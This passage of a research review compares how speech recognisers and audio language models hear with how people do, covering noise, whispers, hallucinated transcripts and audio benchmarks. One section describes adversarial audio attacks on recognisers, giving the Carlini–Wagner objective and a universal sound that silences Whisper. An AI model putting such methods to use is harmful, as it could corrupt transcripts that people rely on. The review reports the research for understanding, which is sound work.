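A developer who tested only clean audio would have picked the system that did worse in crowd noise. The scores are for correct answers rather than correct words, so a garbled transcript could still earn full marks. The voices were synthetic, Billa did not test human listeners, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model.

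Current commercial recognisers also have trouble with babble, at least when the microphone is far from the speaker. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed such recordings to eleven systems in October and November 2026 and found word error rates from 38.7% to 94.9%. Some of the error came from missing responses, as Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips.

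*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports the most lopsided result in favour of people. Nine listeners solved 52% of a set of puzzles with overlapping, noisy or distorted speech, while the best model, GPT-4o, solved 6.9%. But the listeners were given 23 puzzles and the models 131, and the versions of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves were small. Transcripts of overlapping speech improved considerably when other software separated the voices first, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was picking out the right voice.

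### Speech reduced to a few tones or bands

People can understand speech that has lost most of its detail. To make noise-vocoded speech, a program splits a recording into frequency bands, measures how the loudness of each band rises and falls, and applies those changes to plain noise. The result sounds like a harsh whisper and roughly imitates what a cochlear implant transmits. In a 1995 experiment, listeners could follow sentences with only three or four bands after some practice. Sine-wave speech removes even more detail by replacing the voice with a few gliding whistles.

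*Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) tested both on Whisper's small "base" version, measuring errors by counting wrong, missing and extra characters instead of words. Whisper worked adequately with 16 or 64 bands, but with one or four its character error rate approached 200%, so it must have been adding a lot of text that was not in the recording. The team then trained a model that combined Whisper's encoder with a network for recognising speakers. Its error rate was still very poor but stayed below 100%.

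The team tested no listeners, and a score from one study isn't directly comparable with a human score from another. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* notes that studies of vocoded speech use different sentences, noise and processing, and that some give participants hours of practice.

Recognisers respond more like people to some other distortions. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, cut recordings into short pieces and played each piece backwards. People understand the result well when the pieces last up to about 50 milliseconds, and the recognisers' accuracy declined over much the same range.

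However, inserting silences into very fast speech did not help any of the recognisers as it helps people. Speech at three times its normal speed is very hard for people to follow, but the silences make it much easier. In one version, each 250 milliseconds of speech is compressed to 83 and followed by 167 milliseconds of silence, which restores the original rhythm but none of the lost sound. The recognisers were older network designs, and nobody had trained them on such speech.

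Training may well close such gaps. Magaro (2024), in *Optimization under ecological realism reproduces signatures of human speech perception*, compared how people and a network trained on realistic sounds handled many distortions, and found a fairly good match. Training the network on those distortions removed most of the remaining differences, much as training did for image models on LAION-C.

### Whispers that never reach the recogniser

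When people whisper, their vocal cords don't vibrate, so the sound has no regular pitch and is more like noise. Mansoor and colleagues tested 11 live dictation systems, which receive the audio as the user speaks, on 16 whispered messages recorded by one person. Zoom's system, two from AssemblyAI and the open model Qwen3-ASR each left out 26% to 32% of the words. The other seven left out at most 3%.

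Because the first test used only sixteen clips from one speaker, the team repeated it with recordings of 107 people reading the same passage aloud normally and in a whisper. The four systems had word error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech and 7% to 31% on whispered speech. The table shows these rates for some of the systems.

| System | 107 speakers, normal | 107 speakers, whispered | One speaker, whispered messages |
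|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Whisper Large V3, run by the team | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.1% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2% | 8.1% | 30.5% |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR, run by the team | 1.1% | 32.0% | 46.6% |

Some models may have seen this famous passage in training, which could explain why several systems transcribed it so well even when it was whispered. On ordinary quiet dictation, Zoom and GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%, so a test without whispers would not have shown the difference between them.

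Some of these words never reached the recogniser. Many dictation apps first run a voice activity detector, a small model that classifies each short stretch of sound as speech or non-speech. The app can then discard the non-speech, which saves computing and keeps silence away from the recogniser. If the detector misclassifies a whisper as background noise, the recogniser receives a recording with gaps or no recording at all.

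Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper themselves, so they could test this directly. Whisper's error rate on the whispered messages was 10.1% when it received all of the audio. The rate rose to 51.4% when Silero, a popular speech detector, removed the audio it classified as silence. With another detector, TEN, it was 10.7%. Silero had classified only 37% of the whispered audio as speech, compared with 79% for TEN. Making Silero more sensitive helped only a little, as the error rate was still 41.1% at a low threshold.

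Qwen's losses had a similar cause. The team's set-up ran speech detection before the model, and relaxing that detection cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. Outsiders can't see inside Zoom's and AssemblyAI's services. Changing the rules for deciding when a speaker has finished lowered Zoom's losses from 27.6% to 21.2%, but made little or no difference to AssemblyAI's.

The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they released their English recordings and all the transcripts so that others can check the results. They did not measure how well people understand the whispers. However, a team member checked what the speaker had said by listening to the recordings, so the words were audible, at least to someone who had the script.

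### Text that nobody said

Sending all the audio to the recogniser creates the opposite problem. Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips of silence or background noise to OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1, and it produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." When the audio contains no speech, Whisper's decoder can rely only on patterns it learned in training. Much of its training data came from the web, where videos often end by thanking the viewer.

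Transcripts of real speech can also contain invented text. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from a collection of interviews about aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of those, 38%, or around 50 transcripts, contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up association. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

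Most later studies instead measure how often a recogniser writes text when there is no speech. They report much higher rates, but these depend on what the researchers count.

| Recogniser | Audio without speech | Share of clips with text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Faint room noise, words only | 61.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Faint room noise, any output | 100% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Music, words only | 97.0% |
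| Whisper large-v3, another study | Mixed sounds, any output | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% each |
| FunASR | Noise | 29.3% |

The first three rows come from Zolkepli, who had only 42 clips of room noise. The 40.3% is a 2025 result by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports the figures for the three newer recognisers, which have the same problem as Whisper.

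Invented text can also take the form of repetition. When Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2024) transcribed lessons in noisy classrooms for *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0*, Whisper wrote the word "the" 206 times in a row in one lesson. Such repetition explains how de Oliveira and colleagues could record a word error rate of 2,161% for a single clip.

Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It wrote words for 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but transcribed only 41.1% of stock phrases when someone really said them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper both to transcribe phrases such as "thank you for watching" when a voice says them and to leave them out when there is only music. The best resulting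 model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and transcribed 82.7% of the phrases. Over real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

### Unusual voices and dialects

People understand speech much better when they know the speaker's voice. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker who has a condition that affects the muscles used for speech and who breathes through an opening in the neck. People who had never heard the speaker transcribed recordings of one to three words with a character error rate of 118%. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best reached 42%.

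That assistant was significantly more accurate than the personalised recogniser. The comparison slightly favoured the assistant, who already had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face. Still, the result shows that the recordings contained more usable information than the recogniser extracted.

Dialects with little training data remain difficult for commercial systems. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests on Emirati Arabic, all eleven systems had word error rates between 48.8% and 61.8%. Since the dialect has no standard spelling, some of the words counted as errors may be correct but spelled differently in the reference transcript. The team did not test Emirati listeners.

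### Recordings altered to be mistranscribed

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes a recogniser write a sentence of the attacker's choice, dates from 2018. The two researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, designed it as a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla. It searches for a faint added sound, δ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t)

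Here x is the original recording and t is the transcript the attacker has chosen. The first term is the energy of the added sound, δ. The second is small when the recogniser assigns t a high probability as the transcript of the altered recording, and c sets their relative weight. The attack also limits the peak loudness of δ, and lowers that limit until it can find no quieter sound that produces t.

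The attack succeeded on all 100 recordings in the main test, though a listener still hears the original sentence. On average, the added sound's peak was 31 dB below that of the speech, or about 3% of the speech's peak amplitude. Carlini and Wagner compared this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

The recogniser wrote the chosen sentence when it received the altered recordings as files, but not when the researchers played them through a loudspeaker. The attack sets a precise value for each of 16,000 samples a second, but a loudspeaker and a microphone change those values, and a room adds echoes. Sound travels only about 2 centimetres between samples, so even a small change in the microphone's position alters how the echoes overlap.

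Other researchers soon made the added sound more robust by computing it for many simulated rooms at once, as RP2 does with many views of a stop sign. Some got attacks with short phrases to work through a real loudspeaker, though the added sound was generally more noticeable. Researchers also placed the sound where louder speech at nearby frequencies would mask it for listeners. These sounds are within the range of human hearing, unlike the ultrasonic commands that exploit a flaw in microphones.

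Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise gives it little protection against deliberate attacks. In 2022, Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj showed that added sound 35 to 45 dB weaker than the speech could sharply raise Whisper's error rate or make it write a sentence they had chosen. In 2024, a team at Cambridge found a single 0.64-second sound that made Whisper write nothing for more than 97% of the recordings they added it to the start of, so an attacker would not have to compute a new sound for each recording. Both attacks relied on Whisper's published weights.

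Software that cleans up speech before it reaches a person or a recogniser has the same weakness. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports white-box attacks on several such models. The added sound was very hard to hear: listeners in a matching test were right 59% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Mixing in white noise weakened the attack but did not restore the normal output. Sounds computed on one model did only minor damage to others, even though the models were closely related.

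That last result suggests that closed commercial recognisers are harder to attack, since an attacker can't use their weights to compute an adversarial sound. The evidence is indirect because the result concerns denoisers, which output sound rather than text. Even without the weights, an attacker can send a commercial service many slightly different recordings and learn from its transcripts.

The same technique has a defensive use. Websites sometimes ask visitors to type out a spoken code to prove they are human, and for years designers added noise to defeat automatic solvers. Noever and McKee write that this mostly backfired, because the solvers kept improving while blind users could solve one popular version only about 46% of the time. Some newer designs instead add a computed sound that misleads the solvers but leaves the code clear to people.

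## What audio models miss besides words

A transcript of someone shouting "watch out" doesn't record how loud the shout was, whether it came from ahead or behind, or whether tyres were squealing at the same time. Audio language models, which answer questions about sound, could in principle use this information because they process the recording itself. But in tests published in 2026, many did little better than guessing on such questions.

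### Judging one sound and comparing two

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 12 physical properties of sound, including pitch, loudness, duration, direction and distance. In half of the 2,400 questions, the model gets one clip and classifies it, for example as high or low in pitch. In the other half, it gets two clips separated by half a second of silence and picks, for example, the one with the higher pitch. Every question has two options, so guessing scores 50%.

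The team made the differences large enough for people to hear easily. The pitches being compared differ by a semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, while a typical adult can detect a difference a fifth that size or smaller. Three people answered 240 of the questions and got 91% right. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, got 72%, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 67% and GPT-4o-Audio got 59%. About half of the models scored close to 50%. Qwen3-Omni almost matched people at recognising background sounds such as rain or a crowd. But no model got more than 60% on distance or direction, although the direction questions asked only whether a sound came from in front or behind.

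People did better with two sounds than with one on six of the twelve properties and equally well on the other six. The table gives some examples.

| Property | People, one sound | People, two sounds | Qwen3-Omni, one sound | Qwen3-Omni, two sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 87% | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| Loudness | 77% | 97% | 70% | 80% |
| Duration | 83% | 100% | 80% | 73% |
| Reverberation | 100% | 100% | 83% | 52% |
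| Number of sounds | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Average of all twelve | 87% | 95% | 74% | 71% |

People probably do better when comparing two sounds partly because a question about one sound needs a boundary, which the team set at note 65 on a standard numbering scale for pitch and at 2.4 seconds for duration. Few listeners know where note 65 lies, but they don't need to know this to compare two notes. Still, a model that could hear both notes should benefit from this too. Each human figure for a single property comes from only 30 answers, so the rise from 77% to 97% for loudness means 29 right answers instead of 23.

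Joining two clips into one recording may put models at a disadvantage because they have to detect where one clip ends and the other begins. A later test avoided this by presenting each clip in a separate conversation turn.

### Judging damaged recordings

In *MRMAD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested audio models on clean recordings of speech, music and other sounds, and on copies damaged in up to nine ways, such as by adding echo, compressing them heavily or dropping bits of data. In one task, the model heard a clean clip and then a damaged version, and had to identify the kind of damage. In the others, it compared two damaged clips or ranked three by how badly damaged they were.

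Three audio experts and three other people answered 168 of the 8,400 questions. The table compares their scores with those of two models on the full set.

| Task | Guessing | Experts | Other listeners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the damage | 25% | 98.6% | 80.6% | 86.2% | 36.6% |
| Compare two clips | 50% | 99.1% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 60.7% |
| Rank three clips | 25% | 98.6% | 87.5% | 64.3% | 32.4% |

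Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model close to human level. It identified damage better than the non-experts but was clearly worse at ranking, with 17 right answers (70.8%) on the 24 ranking questions that people also answered. The team compared only five models with people on identical questions, and the other four did far worse than both groups of listeners. On the full set, the newer but smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 61% of the damage and OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5 only 28%. The listeners had a small advantage because they heard an example of each kind of damage before they started.

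Many models apparently didn't compare the clips. When the researchers replaced the clean recording with noise or left it out, most of the models they checked did about as well as before. One, MiMo-Audio-Instruct, did better without it. Those models probably based their answers on the damaged clip alone or on the wording of the question.

### Where knowledge of language helps

In *MRMAD*, knowing what a speaker said does not help a model identify the damage. In *RAIL*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on a wider range of tasks, including several in which knowledge of language can make up for poor hearing.

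On three tasks of this kind, the median scores were between 0.56 and 0.74, where 1 means every answer was right. They were between 0.31 and 0.42 on three tasks that depend more directly on the sound, and 0.28 on locating a sound. Guessing would give roughly the same score on location, since the sample questions offer three or five possible answers.

The researchers also gave about 20 questions per task to 24 people, and two to five of them answered each question. The table shows the share of correct answers on this smaller set.

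| Task | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best model on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell similar words apart | 88.5% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Understand distorted speech | 70.3% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Judge instruments and mood in music | 59.2% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Judge rhythm | 75.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Identify single speech sounds | 54.2% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Name a musical note | 45.2% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Locate a sound | 54.8% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

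The tasks that depend on the sound itself were harder for people too, so weak hearing doesn't fully explain the models' lower scores there. From the top three rows to the next three, people's average falls from 73% to 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls from 79% to 48%. The model's drop is about twice as large, which still suggests that it depends more on language than people do.

People scored slightly higher than the best model across all seven tasks, at 64.0% against 61.0%. The gap in locating sounds may not be real. The models' scores on that task are all multiples of one seventeenth, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47.1% seems to be 8 right answers out of 17. One more right answer would have raised its score to 52.9%, almost level with people.

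Memory tests in *RAIL* show a similar split between words and other sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro always picked out the correct order of a list of spoken words and numbers, and people did so 98% of the time. With tones, voices and other sound patterns, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45% right, which no other model beat, and people got 53%.

### Recognising what someone is doing

People often work out what is happening in another room from a series of sounds, such as running water, a cupboard door and the clink of cutlery. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this too. They took 5- to 10-second clips from videos of everyday activities, many filmed with wearable cameras, and asked about 30 models to choose the activity from four options.

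The team varied the difficulty in two ways. A clip could be typical or unusual for its activity, and the wrong options could be activities that sound similar to the right one ("near") or different from it ("distant"). If the right answer is sweeping the floor, another kind of cleaning would probably be a near option and playing an instrument a distant one. Four people answered 301 of the easiest and hardest questions.

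| | Typical clip, distant options | Unusual clip, near options |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 86.4% | 58.0% |
| Majority vote of four people | 96.5% | 69.4% |
| Best model | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| Average model | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Qwen3-Omni scored the 78.0%. The commercial models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which were both fairly old when the paper appeared in September 2026, so the best current models may do better. The low average includes some small models designed mainly for speech.

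The researchers used another audio model, CLAP, to decide which clips were typical and which activities sounded alike. This could have made the questions hard only for machines, but people's scores fell too, by 28 points. People and models struggled with mostly different activities. Only one of the five activities people found hardest was among the models' five hardest, on both the easy and the hard questions.

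Most models got worse at naming the activity in a clip when they were asked to list the sounds first. But 25 of 26 models did better when they chose a broad category, such as domestic activities, and then a specific activity than when they gave both answers at once. The broad category narrows the choice, while listing sounds adds another step where the model can make a mistake.

### Human-like hearing and accurate hearing

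An audio model can describe a recording accurately and still miss what a person would hear. A musical note with a pitch of 200 vibrations a second usually also contains weaker tones at 400, 600 and 800. If an engineer removes the 200 tone, most people still hear the same pitch, because the remaining tones together form a pattern that repeats 200 times a second. A model that reports no tone at 200 has missed the pitch those people hear.

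*Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) tests models on ten such illusions. Some, including the missing tone and the faint third note from two violins, come mainly from the physics of sound and the ear. Others also depend on knowledge of speech or music. For example, people often hear a complete word when a noise replaces part of it.

The team scored each model with an index:

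index = share of answers that match listeners − share that match the physical signal

Listeners score 1 by definition, because the team kept only recordings that had produced the illusion in its 20 participants. All 20 had absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for reference, so they were not typical listeners. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly followed the signal on the physical illusions but sided with listeners when language or music was involved:

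Physical illusions: 0.261 − 0.739 = −0.478

Illusions that also depend on knowledge: 0.707 − 0.322 = 0.385

A high index doesn't prove that a model hears anything like a person. A model that always gave the answer that fits the illusion would average 0.799, well above the best model's 0.455. The team therefore included ordinary recordings without an illusion, and no model combined a high index with reliable answers on these. The index also depended heavily on how the question was worded. One rewording lowered Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's average from −0.297 to −0.896.

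Which kind of hearing is better depends on the job. Software that adjusts music for a phone's small loudspeaker should predict that listeners will still hear a bass note the loudspeaker can barely produce. A system that checks an engine for faults should report only what is in the signal. Filling in a word hidden by a cough is useful in conversation, but in a court transcript it would be better to mark the gap.

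### Lost in the encoder or unused by the language model

Many audio language models use an encoder trained for transcription, often Whisper's. A good speech recogniser produces the same words whether the speaker is near or far, loud or quiet. Training an encoder to transcribe therefore does little to preserve these differences and may remove them.

A probe can test whether an encoder's output still contains the information. Sun and colleagues took the encoders from eight models and, without changing them, trained small classifiers on their output. They trained a separate classifier for each property and type of question, using half of the 100 questions for training and half for testing. The probes averaged at least 60% with every encoder, while most of the full models averaged about 50%. For some properties, such as pitch and loudness, certain probes came close to 90%. The encoders had kept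 information that the full models didn't use, except in Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, where the full models did at least as well as their probes.

The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each one was trained on 50 questions of exactly the same kind and the full models were not. Training the language model on those questions, with the encoder still frozen, would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in training.

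When a probe fails, the encoder's output may still contain the information in a form that a small classifier can't learn from 50 examples. Probes often scored below 60% at recognising background sounds such as rain, yet three of the eight full models correctly answered at least 97% of the questions about those sounds. So the probes are good evidence that the encoders kept pitch and loudness, but weak evidence that they lost anything.

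Li and colleagues used another method. They compared the numbers that reach the language model for a clean clip with those for a damaged version. For each short stretch of sound, they calculated a similarity:

similarity = (z · z′) / (|z| × |z′|)

Here z is the list of numbers for the clean clip and z′ is the list for the damaged one. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional. In SALMONN, an older research model, the similarity stayed high even for severe damage, so the language model may not have received much of the evidence of damage. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the similarity fell clearly as the damage increased, but the model still identified only 27% of the damage to speech, so it apparently made little use of the difference in its input.

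High similarity also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Suppose each list has 1,000 numbers, all equal to 1, and the damage changes one of them to −1. The similarity is still 998 / 1,000, or 0.998, but a classifier that looked at the changed number could detect the damage every time. The team also took its measurements after the small network that connects the encoder to the language model, so any loss could have happened in either the encoder or that network.

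### Merged channels, time steps and text

The loss of left and right is easier to demonstrate. For a sound from the left, the delay between the ears is at most about 0.7 milliseconds, or around 11 samples at 16,000 a second, so a stereo recording captures it. Many systems then average the two channels:

mono = (left + right) / 2

If the sound moves to the mirror-image position on the right, the two channels swap and their average stays the same, so no encoder or language model can then tell the two positions apart. Li and colleagues converted all their clips to a single channel because most current models are designed for this format.

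Sounds from the front and back reach the two ears at nearly the same time, and people tell them apart largely because the head and outer ears change the tone. Some of that change can remain in a single channel, so the probes in *SonicBench* could score above 60% on direction even if the encoders had lost left and right. *RAIL* does test left and right, and its low scores fit this explanation, but none of these studies gave the same model both merged and separate channels. *SonicBench* includes BAT, a model with an encoder designed for spatial sound, but BAT gave almost no valid answers, so its score is little evidence of what the encoder can do.

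Coarse time steps are a less convincing cause. GLM-4-Voice converts speech into 12.5 steps a second and MiMo-Audio uses 25, so each step covers 80 or 40 milliseconds. This could blur very short events, although the numbers for one step can describe changes within it. But both models also scored about 50% on tempo in *SonicBench*, where the boundary between slow and fast music is 100 beats a minute. At that tempo, beats are 600 milliseconds apart, or seven and a half of GLM-4-Voice's steps. In *MRMAD*, MiMo-Audio-Instruct was also better at noticing brief gaps from lost data than at recognising reverberation, which lasts much longer.

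Jin and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to training dominated by text. The language model has usually learned from enormous amounts of text before it receives any sound, and people seldom write down the exact pitch or direction of what they hear. The strong results with words and weak ones with other sounds fit this account, but the study didn't vary the training to test it. Only DIFFA-2 clearly succeeded with pitch, naming 70% of the notes, compared with 45% for people. Its connecting network also draws on Whisper's middle layers, which Jin and colleagues think keep detail about how something sounds as well as which words it contains.

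Longer reasoning is unlikely to help a model that has misheard a sound, much as it did little for picture puzzles when the model had encoded the image only once. Of three models with an optional reasoning mode in *SonicBench*, only MiMo-Audio improved noticeably. In one example, it had to decide which of two clips had more echo. It answered correctly without reasoning, but with reasoning it wrote a false description of the clips and chose the wrong one. The encoder had probably captured the difference in echo, but the model's false description then outweighed it.
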